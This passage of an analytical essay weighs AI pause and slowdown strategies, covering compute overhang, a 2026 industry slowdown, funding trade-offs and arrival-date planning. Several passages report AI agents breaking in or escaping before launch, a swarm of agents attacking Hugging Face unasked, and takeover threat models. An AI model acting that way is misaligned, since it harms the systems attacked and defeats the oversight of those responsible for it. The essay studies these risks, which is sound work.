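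Although none of these break-ins came close to an existential catastrophe, they show that a more dangerous system might escape before anyone decided to launch it, and that outsiders might not hear about the early warnings for months. A company that holds a product back from customers can also still use it internally to build the next one. If that happens, the takeoff continues during what looks to the public like a pause.

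### What builds up during a pause

Suppose a government bans the training of new frontier models for two years but lets chip factories and researchers carry on. Assume, for illustration, that available computing power quadruples each year, as in Gan's scenario, and that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year. Effective computing power then grows 12-fold each year.

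Without the ban, a company might train a new model every six months, each with about 3.5 times the effective computing power of the last. When the ban ends, its first new model can have 144 times as much as the last one before the ban. This is a jump of four generations, so safety researchers have had no chance to find the faults that the three skipped models would have had, or governments to adapt to those models.

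The size of the jump and the actual delay from the ban depend on what continues while the ban is in force. The last column shows the delay in reaching a level of effective computing power that developers would otherwise have reached after the two years ended.

| What keeps growing during the ban | Effective computing power at the restart | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms | 144 times the old level | None |
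| Chips only | 16 times | 11 months |
| Algorithms only | 9 times | 13 months |
| Neither | The old level | 2 years |

In the first row, when the ban ends, developers are exactly where they would have been without it. If superintelligence would have arrived in five years, it still does. The ban also removes the weaker models that would have given some warning, so it is worse than doing nothing unless researchers and lawmakers make unusually good use of the time while it is in force.

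Lifland's modelling of a real case gives a similar result on a small scale. In this case, a company delays the main training run for its next model by six weeks but continues its other research. Dangerous capabilities then arrive a median of only two to three days later, although Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. On these figures, the company has to delay the run by about 17 days to delay dangerous capabilities by one. The effect is probably this small because the company's researchers keep finding improvements that they can use when the run begins.

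An overhang can also bring in new competitors. If the cost of training a given system halves every year, a system that costs $10 billion today will cost about $300 million in five years, which many more companies and governments could afford. McAleese expects that with more competitors, the race would be more intense and agreement harder to reach. Small developers may have no money for a safety team, and inspectors are less likely to notice them. McAleese and Bostrom both describe a worst case in which anyone could eventually run a dangerous system on a personal computer.

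Several things could keep this worry from coming true. Most obviously, governments could restrain hardware as well, which would move the world to a lower row of the table. Chip production might also slow by itself, because companies have less reason to buy chips for training runs they aren't allowed to start, though they would still need chips to serve customers with existing models. A ban on large experiments would probably slow algorithmic progress too, since researchers often need to test an idea at scale to learn whether it works.

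Governments could also control the restart. In the example, a rule could let each new model use at most 3.5 times the effective computing power of the last, with six months of testing after each. Developers would then need another two years to take the same four steps. Progress would be much less sudden, but the regulator would have to enforce the limit just when every company had the means to exceed it. Companies could also use the spare chips for safety research, as in Gan's model, and a larger stock of chips would then help.

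Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose something close to the last row. In Bostrom's summary of their book, nations would enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Such a ban directly answers the overhang objection, and critics who picture a treaty that stops only training runs haven't addressed this proposal.

The ban on algorithm research would be the hardest part to enforce. Inspectors can find a large data centre by its demand for electricity, but a better algorithm may fit on a few pages. If algorithms kept improving at the rate in the example, the computing power needed for a given system would fall almost 60,000-fold in ten years. Progress would surely be slower without large experiments, but a long-lasting treaty would still have to cover smaller and smaller collections of chips, and enforcement would become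 more intrusive.

### How a pause could backfire

Overhang is one of 14 ways Bostrom thinks a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. In several others, development moves to less careful people. Work could continue abroad, underground or in the armed forces. Treaty signatories could cheat, or their accusations of cheating could escalate into conflict. Campaigning for a pause could also intensify the race by convincing governments that AI is a strategic prize.

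Supporters of a pause can partly answer the concern about China. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the United States has other ways to slow China down and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. He especially doubts that Chinese companies would advance the frontier far on their own. That doubt makes sense, because copying a leader's methods is easier than discovering the next ones. But the argument supports only a pause of limited length, and it weakens with each month the leader pauses.

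Lifland's plan is meant to limit the danger. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. The plan depends on the United States detecting what China is doing soon enough to respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's models of rival companies, slow detection can keep both sides racing, which suggests that this part of the plan could go badly wrong.

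In a 2022 essay in favour of slowing AI down, Katja Grace argued that if the winner of an AI race is likely to die along with everyone else, a country that understands this has little reason to race. She also pointed out that societies have held back other technologies with obvious uses, such as human genetic engineering and much of nuclear power. These examples are good evidence that restraint is possible, but weaker evidence about AI, because few of those technologies promised a decisive military advantage to whoever developed them first.

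The harm from development moving elsewhere depends on how much a careful developer can reduce the risk. Suppose the careful developer would launch at a 5% risk and its rival at 30%. Losing the lead then raises the risk by 25 percentage points. If alignment is so hard that the figures are 60% and 70%, losing the lead raises it by only 10. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risk very small, so he has a strong reason to care who builds superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would kill everyone no matter who built it, so to them a lost lead hardly matters. Much of the disagreement about China is therefore a disagreement about r.

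Bostrom's list also includes ways a pause could damage the cause of caution. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people reluctant to try again. If people ignore the warnings and nothing terrible happens, they may trust the next warning less. Badly designed rules could keep safety staff busy with paperwork. A loud campaign could radicalise some supporters and lead AI companies to sideline safety researchers.

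In 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. The companies carried on, and no catastrophe followed. On Bostrom's account, this should have discredited the letter's signatories. Yet in September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI expressed support. This is only a rough test, but an ignored warning evidently doesn't make later ones hopeless. The letter may not have helped either, since Amodei attributes his change of mind to faster progress and a serious security incident, and still thinks the earlier proposal came too soon. Bostrom allows that a failed campaign can do some good, for example if governments fund safety research as a more acceptable alternative.

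The remaining dangers arise if a pause works too well. It could cause a recession and make people see the world as a fight over fixed resources. It would prolong exposure to the dangers of existing AI. Enforcing it could require a powerful system of control, which might gradually become totalitarian. A short moratorium could also become a permanent ban.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with help from genetically engineered geniuses. They can fairly reply that an expiry date would be reckless if nobody had worked out how to build superintelligence safely by then. In Binder's model, too, launching 20 years late does much less harm than launching 20 years early. But their treaty needs a way to establish that the safety problem has been solved, or Bostrom's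 fear of a ban that never ends will be justified, whatever they intend.

The best answer to the fear of totalitarianism is that inspectors would need to watch chip factories and data centres, not private citizens. This is convincing while dangerous systems need enormous amounts of computing power. If algorithms improve until an ordinary computer is enough, the treaty will either fail or require monitoring people. Policing algorithms as well, which is the full answer to overhang, therefore strengthens the totalitarianism objection.

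Bostrom says these failures are "many and quite plausible" but gives no probabilities for them. Their number matters less than the starting risk. Suppose a pause cuts the risk from 60% to 30% if it works and raises it to 75% if it backfires. Leaving aside the other harms of waiting, the pause is worth trying unless it has more than a two-thirds chance of backfiring. If the risk instead starts at 10%, and the pause would either cut it to 5% or raise it to 25%, anything more than a one-in-four chance of backfiring is enough to rule it out. These figures are invented, but in the doom scenario, where catastrophe is already likely, a clumsy pause has less room to make matters worse and more room to improve them.

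### The slowdown of 2026

Amodei's September essay gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been helping to build its successors since about the summer, and progress had accelerated sharply. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet. He wanted developers to keep training models but spend longer making each one safe, and he thought "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

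That claim implies a high λ. To halve the risk in two years, researchers would have to remove about 29% of the remaining risk each year, and to cut it from 60% to 1% in that time, 87% a year. The 29% rate is higher than the 10% in many of the earlier examples but well below what Gan assumes for a company that puts all its computing power into safety. Amodei's claim is reasonable if AI can do much of the safety research. Lifland doesn't believe that developers are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence, even with AI's help. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

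Politicians were less receptive than the companies. The commentator Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei also called for limits on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Those limits would protect the American lead during a slowdown, but they make it harder to present the slowdown as a shared interest. The two governments have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help with verification later but doesn't slow AI development.

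In late September, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns. The pause came after the model was built but before it launched, and it shows that a leading company will sometimes keep a finished product from customers even when its competitors are close behind.

Anthropic's pause came earlier in the process. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would put off the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would extend the delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory. He said no particular incident had caused the decision. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and its shares rose by about 16% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence of why they rose, but investors plainly didn't treat the delay as a disaster.

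Lifland estimates that this six-week delay gains only two or three days. A less conspicuous measure may matter more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law to limit how fast AI can improve itself. A company that develops a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait as an experiment.

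| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are Lifland's median estimates, and he stresses that they are very uncertain. He generously assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A waiting period gains more time than a postponed training run because it repeatedly interrupts the process by which each model speeds up work on the next. But even the longer wait adds less than half of the shorter period Amodei hoped for. With a λ of 10%, five extra months would lower a 60% risk by less than three percentage points.

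The wider pace of development hasn't visibly slowed. Weeks before the November announcement, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. WSOC-TV reports that METR's researchers attribute much of the speedup to help from AI. At the new speed, the company loses as much progress in a six-week delay as it would have lost in a twelve-week delay a year earlier, but it also makes up the lost ground twice as fast.

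Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. This verification has started, but according to thezvi, neither company is giving evaluators all of that access, because both also want to protect their trade secrets. If verification is difficult even with willing companies, it would be harder under a treaty between governments that distrust each other.

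These episodes are evidence that companies can delay a release or a training run without being forced to. No company has yet delayed long enough to use up its lead, and neither government has required anyone to stop. Nobody has measured the risk of catastrophe before and after the delays, so these episodes don't show that the delays reduced it. The first useful test will be whether Anthropic starts training in January and what safety results it publishes to justify the decision.

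In his November essay, Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. The first reason applies only if China does not pause too, and in January he agreed that a pause by every competitor would be better for the world. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. If he would not, his case depends on his belief that developers can make AI safe. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that they could not, but thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would find out.

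## Dividing money between safety research, delay and other risks

A donor or government that worries about superintelligence can spend its next million dollars in three ways. It can pay for safety research, which raises λ, the share of the transition risk r that each year of waiting removes. It can try to delay the launch. Or it can lower h, the yearly risk of existential catastrophe from other causes, for example by paying for biosecurity or diplomacy between nuclear powers.

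### A worked example

The simple waiting model puts all three on one scale, the chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch. Suppose r starts at 50%, λ is 10%, h is 0.1% and the launch is five years away. The chance of a safe outcome is then about 69%. Three changes would improve it (these figures, and those in the next table, are new arithmetic with inputs chosen for illustration, not published estimates):

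- A tenth more safety progress each year, which raises λ to 11%, adds about 1.5 percentage points.
- One more year before the launch adds about 2.8 points.
- Halving h adds about 0.2 points.

These figures don't measure effects per dollar, so they don't show that a donor should fund efforts to delay AI. The sizes of the changes are also arbitrary. A tenth more progress for five years amounts to half a year of extra research, so it adds about half as much as a full extra year. A fifth more progress would add 2.9 points, slightly more than the delay.

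To choose between them, the donor needs to know what each option costs. In this example, a year of delay is a better buy than 10% more safety progress if it costs less than about 1.9 times as much. Halving h is a better buy than the same safety progress only if it costs less than about an eighth as much.

Nobody has reliable figures for any of these costs. For safety research, the donor would need to know how far r falls for each extra million dollars, which is much harder to find out than how many researchers it employs. For delay, she would need to know the chance that a campaign or law succeeds, how much of the delay lasts once an overhang is released, and what people lose by getting the benefits of AI later. For reducing h, she would need to know the cost of each programme and the share of the danger it addresses. Halving h would be hard. On Ord's figures, halving the risk from engineered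 pandemics would lower h by less than a fifth, which adds only about 0.06 points in the example.

### When the ranking changes

The order depends heavily on how far away the launch already is. The table keeps the same starting values and changes only the planned launch date.

| Planned launch | Chance of a safe outcome | Gain from a tenth more safety progress | Gain from one more year | Gain from halving h |
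|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 1 year | 55% | 0.4 points | 4.2 points | 0.03 points |
| In 5 years | 69% | 1.5 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| In 10 years | 81% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| In 20 years | 91% | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| In 40 years | 95% | 0.3 | Slightly negative | 1.9 |

If launch is a year away, faster research has almost no time to make a difference, and delay does nearly ten times as much good. If launch is 40 years away, research will have removed most of the risk from AI by then, while the other dangers will have built up for decades, so halving h does the most good and further delay does slight harm.

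The best use of money also depends on the starting risk. If r starts at 90% and the launch is five years away, a tenth more safety progress adds 2.6 points, an extra year adds 5.1 and halving h adds only 0.1. If r starts at 5%, the same changes add 0.15, 0.19 and 0.24 points, so halving h helps most. Someone who accepts the doom scenario and someone who thinks AI is fairly safe could therefore agree on every cost and still fund different causes. A much higher h also strengthens the case for lowering it. If r starts at 50% but h is 1% a year, halving h adds 1.7 points, which exceeds the gain from a tenth more safety progress.

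### How each use of money affects the others

Delay is worth little if nobody uses the time for safety work. If all safety work stopped during the extra year in the example, the chance of a safe outcome would fall by 0.07 points instead of rising by 2.8. People would still gain a year of life before a fatal launch.

Gan's model of a takeoff shows how much depends on what a company does with its chips during a pause. At full speed, the takeoff in his scenario carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. The following figures come from his formula for a one-month pause at the start, after which the company develops AI at the pace it would have followed anyway:

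- If the company moves the chips it used for capability research to safety research, the risk falls to about 68%.
- If it keeps safety research at its usual level, the risk falls to 72%.
- If it gives all its chips to customers, the risk falls only to about 74%, and that improvement comes from what the company learns by studying models already in use.

A donor who campaigns for a pause should therefore care about its terms as well as its length. On these figures, a month of pause with the freed chips used for safety research removes over four times as much risk as a month with every chip used to serve customers.

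Safety research and delay also change each other's value. In the worked example, each makes the other more useful as long as the launch is less than ten years away, because faster research achieves more when it has longer to run. Beyond ten years, they start to make each other less useful, because either one can remove most of the risk, leaving less for the other to remove.

Spending on biosecurity or peace has its largest effect when it makes a longer wait possible. In the earlier case, where λ is 2%, r starts at 50% and h is 1%, the best wait is about 20 years and gives a 54% chance of a safe outcome. Cutting h to 0.1% raises that chance to 65% if the launch date stays the same. But the lower h also lengthens the best wait to almost 118 years, and waiting that long raises the chance to 85%. Nearly two-thirds of the benefit comes from the longer wait, and a donor who counted only the disasters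 prevented during the first 20 years would miss that part.

McAleese likewise says that reducing other existential risks might let humanity safely postpone superintelligence if alignment needed more time. He also recommends that strategies needing a lot of cooperation be carried out while peace lasts, which is a reason to spend on an AI agreement before relations get worse.

### What safety and delay cost customers

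*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to putting a price on reducing the risk of catastrophe, measuring cost by the services an AI company's customers lose. In the paper's scenario, the company normally gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. If customers give up about 0.4% of the value of five years' services so that the company can do more safety research, with no delay to AI, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%.

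A policy from his work on risk ceilings goes much further. The company spends seven and a half months entirely on safety research, then follows its normal development path with a delay of the same length, while keeping a larger share of its chips in safety research. The risk falls to 8%, and customers lose 4.1% of the value of five years' services. This further 43-point reduction in risk costs about ten times as much as the smaller programme's 24-point reduction. It may well be worth the cost, but in this comparison safety research without delay is the cheapest way to reduce risk.

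Most of the loss also comes early. Customers would lose about half the value of their services over the first two years, and a company would find that very hard to accept if its competitors were still serving everyone.

Returns to safety research fall quickly in this model. Doubling safety's share of computing power from 5% to 10% speeds up safety progress by only about a fifth. Increasing progress by a tenth, as in the worked example, takes 44% more computing power, so spending has to rise by more than a tenth.

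A company can also take chips for safety from capability research, which delays development somewhat. At the allocation Gan examines, this removes 25% more danger than taking the same number of chips from customers, but it also postpones the better AI that customers are waiting for. If customers could use all the chips released when development ends, taking chips from them now removes about a third more danger for each unit of service they lose. If they could use none of those chips, taking chips from capability research removes more danger per unit of lost service, by about the same margin.

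All of this depends on a guess about how productive safety research is. Suppose a regulator wants to keep the monthly danger within the same limit but can't rule out that research is only 69% as productive as Gan assumes. The company then has to spend a full year on safety before it continues, and customers lose 13% of five years' services instead of 4.1%. Better evidence about λ would be valuable even if it didn't make any AI system safer, because it would help regulators avoid requiring unnecessary precautions.

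### When delay is not for sale

A donor can't simply pay AI companies to wait. They are under pressure to keep up with their rivals, and each may believe that it is more careful than the others, as Charles Jones suggests in an article by Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school. The sums involved are also far beyond what charities could match.

A donor can buy only a chance of delay, for instance by funding work on treaties, inspection methods or new laws. Suppose a campaign costs as much as increasing safety progress by a tenth. In the worked example, the campaign is the better choice only if it has more than a 52% chance of gaining a full year. If there is also a 10% chance that it backfires and brings the launch forward by a year, it needs about a 64% chance of success. Few political campaigns have odds that good. But if increasing safety progress by a tenth turns out to be expensive,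 most campaigns would cost less than that and could be worth funding at lower odds.

Governments are in a different position because they can order a delay. Writing and enforcing the rule might cost them little, but the public would get new medicines later and the economy would grow more slowly. Governments can also combine delay with research. Jones suggests taxing the specialised chips that AI companies use and spending the revenue on safety research. The tax would probably also slow AI a little by making computing power more expensive.

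### Jones's estimate of the right amount

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the arrival of advanced AI as given and asks how much people should spend to make it safer. He concludes that they should probably spend more than 1% of GDP a year, even if they place no value on future generations.

He starts from the value that American government agencies put on preventing a death, about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of GDP per head. He also notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%. He claims only that people accept large losses to avoid risks of this order, not that the response to Covid was the right size.

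In the model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for ten years. AI then either kills everyone or doesn't. If they spend x on safety, the remaining risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx),

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α is how effective the money is. People should keep increasing x until another dollar of consumption is worth as much to them as the extra chance of survival that the dollar would buy.

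In his main case, Jones assumes a 1% risk, half of which spending can remove. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The table shows the best level of spending in this case and how it changes when he varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (main case) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
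| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| The danger comes in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

He also ran ten million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, including risks from zero to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, where the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

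The high value of life makes large spending on safety reasonable only if the spending works. In the main case, the first dollar spent on safety is worth roughly three dollars of consumption. If the money were one-fifth as effective, that dollar would be worth about 60 cents of consumption, and the best amount to spend would be nothing.

The table also shows that with 20 years instead of five, people spend less each year and still end up with a lower risk. Jones's model doesn't let people pay for a later date, so it can't compare delay with safety research, but this result suggests that the two complement each other.

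His figures are for a much lower risk than the doom scenario's. Putting a 60% risk into the same formula, with everything else unchanged, gives a best spending level of about 56% of GDP a year. No country would spend that much for ten years, and a risk of about 31% would still remain because spending can't reduce half of the original risk. In the doom scenario, a government would have good reason to look for other ways to lower the risk, and a later launch is the obvious candidate if the half that spending can't reduce mainly takes time to solve.

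### How much people spend now

Current spending is tiny by comparison. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give grants, estimates that the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and will give about $1 billion in 2026. Its estimates for all the funders it lists add up to roughly $540 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. Many of these estimates are best guesses, and the totals count some money twice because funders give to one another.

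The bulletin leaves out what companies and governments spend, so $1.8 billion isn't a total. A survey, *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, estimated that safety teams at four AI companies cost about $32 million a year in 2023, but that figure is badly out of date. Gan cites Anthropic as saying that it used about 6% of its research computing power for safety in one week of 2026. One week at one company is too little data to estimate spending across the industry.

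One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion, over 170 times what the listed funders expect to give in 2026. Companies and governments would have to spend more than $300 billion to close that gap.

These figures also show how uncertain the costs are. In the worked example, 10% more safety progress lowers the risk at launch by about 5% of its value. If progress rose in proportion to charitable funding, this would cost about $180 million a year, or $0.9 billion over five years. Under Jones's main assumption about effectiveness, the same proportional reduction would cost about $4.6 trillion, roughly 5,000 times the five-year total. The low estimate ignores diminishing returns and company spending, while the high one depends on a value that Jones chose for illustration.

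Safety research may be limited by a lack of skilled researchers rather than a lack of money. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has argued that skilled researchers are harder to find than funding, since donors can raise money quickly but training takes years. The usual reply is that money pays for the training. If both are right, a sudden increase in funding would raise λ only after a lag, which is a serious problem if the launch is five years away.

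Spending on AI is also hard to divide between research and delay. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave 86% of its 2025 funding to AI and 7% to biosecurity. But its main donor, Jaan Tallinn, lists speed limits and off-switches for AI among his priorities, so some of the 86% goes to slowing AI down.

### Actions that help whether or not AI should be delayed

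McAleese responds to the uncertainty about delay by looking for actions that are very likely to help in a wide range of circumstances. He excludes speeding up AI, because it leaves less time for alignment. He also excludes slowing it down, because that could create an overhang or expose the world to other dangerous technologies for longer. His list of "robustly positive" actions has five items:

- research on existential risk and AI strategy, in case everyone has missed a consideration that would reverse the conclusion
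- AI safety research, along with training more people to do it
- work on other existential risks
- efforts to keep the peace, limit climate change and reduce poverty, so that countries are more willing to cooperate
- making existential risk better known, especially among people with power.

The worked example supports the central part of this list. More safety progress and a lower h improve the chance of survival at every launch date in the table, while an extra year of delay reduces it at the latest date. A donor who doesn't know when superintelligence will arrive, or whether a delay would be wise, can therefore support safety progress and a lower h without worrying that either will make survival less likely. She may still divide her money badly between them, since lowering h does almost nothing if the launch is a year away.

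Safety research can backfire, because some of it makes AI more useful and so brings the launch closer. McAleese is too confident when he says this is unlikely. In the worked example, work that produces a tenth more safety progress does net harm if it also brings the launch forward by more than about five and a half months. Donors can reduce this danger by favouring work with little commercial use, such as tests for deception or methods of inspecting a finished system.

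Raising awareness is the weakest option, because a minister who learns that superintelligence could end civilisation may decide to regulate it or may conclude that his country has to build it first. Strategy research is safer and probably cheap. It could show whether an extra million dollars lowers r more through safety research or through a longer wait, which would improve later decisions about how to divide the money.

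## Which arrival dates safety work should plan for

The donor in the worked example knew when the launch would come, but a real donor has only a rough probability for each date. The work that helps most if AI arrives in 2028 may do little good if it arrives in 2045. She should weigh each date by both its probability and its leverage, meaning the good that a given effort does if AI arrives then. A date with a 20% chance deserves more effort than one with a 50% chance if its leverage is three times as high.

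### Why early dates may count for more

If AI arrives early, fewer people will have worked on making it safe, so one more person makes a bigger difference. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this into a formula. He compared AI that arrives within 20 years with AI that arrives in the 50 years after that. Because nobody knew how hard the safety problem was, he assumed that each doubling of the total research would add about the same amount to the chance of solving it. One more year of work then matters ten times as much if the total is 100 years as it does if the total is 1,000. This gives

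value of early work ÷ value of late work = (p₁/p₂) × (n₁/n₂) × (r₂/r₁),

where 1 stands for the early period and 2 for the late one. Here p is the probability that AI arrives in that period, n is how relevant today's research will prove to be, and r is the total research that people will have done by then.

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated the three ratios, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. They thought late AI was more than four times as likely as early AI, yet the formula makes extra research for early AI about three times as valuable as extra research for late AI. This result depends heavily on the last ratio, for which their estimates ran from 1.4 to 30. The lowest estimate would make early work less than half as valuable as late work.

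A second calculation assumes that work attracts more work, so that a field 1% larger today stays 1% larger at every later date. Under this assumption, work on early AI loses most of its advantage, and work on late AI is about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two calculations.

His early period ended in 2035, and some forecasters now think AI is about as likely to arrive by then as later. If the odds are equal and his other medians are unchanged, both calculations come out in favour of early AI, by 15 to 1 and 3 to 1. The other medians have surely changed too, since the field is much bigger than it was in 2015.

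Early arrival is probably also more dangerous, which leaves more risk for safety work to remove. But if a launch in 2028 would almost certainly end in catastrophe whatever anyone did, an extra researcher would achieve very little, and someone convinced of this might do more good by preparing for later dates.

Someone who spends years preparing for an unlikely early arrival will usually look foolish afterwards. Cotton-Barratt suspects that this discourages people from doing such work, which is a reason to expect too little of it.

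### What later dates allow

More time lets the safety field grow and helps people understand the dangers better. Researchers have studied some dangers, such as the use of AI to stage a coup, in depth for only a few years.

Some projects can help only if advanced AI takes a long time to arrive. Forethought's examples are introducing school pupils to AI safety, building a safety community in China, and backing candidates for state office who may later reach national office. Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques are most valuable if advanced AI comes soon.

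Late arrival has drawbacks for people now working on safety. Governments and other funders will have had time to notice the danger, so each person's work will probably matter less. Many safety researchers also have influence because they work at or with the leading AI companies, and that influence will fade if other companies, a government project or China takes the lead.

### Forethought's three scenarios

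The earliest of the three dates in Forethought's note for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2027. If it happens by then, one of today's leading American companies will very probably get there first, in a world much like the present one. By 2035, China might be ahead, and today's leading companies may have fallen behind after a slump in AI investment. By 2045, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead.

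Forethought separates two ways of doing good:

- Work against AI takeover is worth the reduction in the probability of takeover, multiplied by the value of the future if there is no takeover.
- Work on the future's quality is worth the improvement in that value, multiplied by the probability that there is no takeover.

Preventing an AI takeover in 2027 achieves less if a dictator is likely to use AI to seize power anyway. People arguing about timelines usually overlook this because they consider only how much safety work can reduce the risk.

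Two researchers, Mia and Will, each estimated four probabilities to compare the value of the future across the three dates. Each estimate assumes that there is no takeover and that everything in the rows above it has gone well. Multiplying the four probabilities gives the chance of a future close to the best possible.

| Probability | Mia: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | Will: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
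| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| No other major catastrophe | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Enough powerful people have good enough values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well and strike good bargains between rival values | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| All four | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.16 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.042 |

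Forethought concludes that the future is worth 30–50% more on medium timelines than on short ones, and 55–90% more than on long ones. The 90% figure seems to contain an error. Forethought gives Mia's total for 2045 as 0.14, but her four probabilities multiply to 0.157. Using 0.157 instead reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 on her figures from 93% to about 75%.

The main argument against advanced AI arriving in 2027 is that a fast takeoff could let a small group seize power before institutions react. Mia puts the risk of such a coup, if the United States gains a decisive advantage, at 22% in 2027, 10% in 2035 and 7% in 2045. The main argument against arrival in 2045 is that authoritarian governments are growing more influential. She gives China a 10% chance of a decisive advantage in 2027, 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2045, and thinks extreme concentration of power is about 50% likely if China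 gets one.

The table supports these reasons less clearly than the note suggests. Between 2027 and 2035, the row on extreme concentration of power improves by only 5–8%, while the bottom two rows improve by 10–22% each. Some of the improvement in those two rows still concerns power, because rule by a hundred people wouldn't meet the 20-person threshold for extreme concentration. The two researchers also disagree about what goes wrong by 2045. Mia's estimate falls most for how well people reflect and bargain. Will's estimate for that hardly changes, and his falls most for the values of the powerful.

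Forethought calls the note rough. Its researchers initially expected the future to be better on longer timelines, and they say a slightly different model, or guesses made on a different day, could have ranked short timelines first. They consider the method more important than the numbers. The guesses about China deserve particular caution because they depend on predicting how its government would behave two decades from now.

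### Why researchers and donors get different advice

On these figures, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in 2035 would have to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027 to do as much good. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers can manage this. They can start at once, and a field with little time left will be short of skilled people.

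Donors face the opposite problem, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two when new organisations need time to hire and train staff. If AI arrives later and the takeoff is slow, donors may also be able to pay for AIs that do research under human control. They could then run as many copies as they could afford, without recruiting anyone.

Forethought therefore thinks work against takeover has the most leverage if AI arrives in two to ten years. Direct work best suits the near end of that range, and funding the far end. For work on the quality of the future, Forethought favours planning for arrival more than ten years away, because takeover is less likely by then. Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 40% if AI arrives in 2027 and 70% if it arrives in 2045 (invented figures). The same improvement to the future is then worth 1.75 times as much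 with the 2045 arrival. If the 2027 chance is only 10%, it is worth seven times as much, so this part of the advice is stronger when early AI is likely to end in catastrophe.

These comparisons consider only leverage, but the choice also depends on how likely each arrival date is. If a researcher gives 2027 a 5% chance and 2035 a 30% chance, her work would need more than six times as much leverage in the 2027 case before she should plan for that date instead.

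### Planning for a broad range

In an interview, Toby Ord argues that people should plan for a wide range of arrival dates instead of choosing one (Wiblin 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*). His median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the speed of scientific progress. His 80% range runs from three to a hundred years away.

Ord illustrates the danger of planning for a single date with one of Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts, which gives a 28% chance that such AI arrives in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A plan that suits only the most likely term would be wrong about two times in three.

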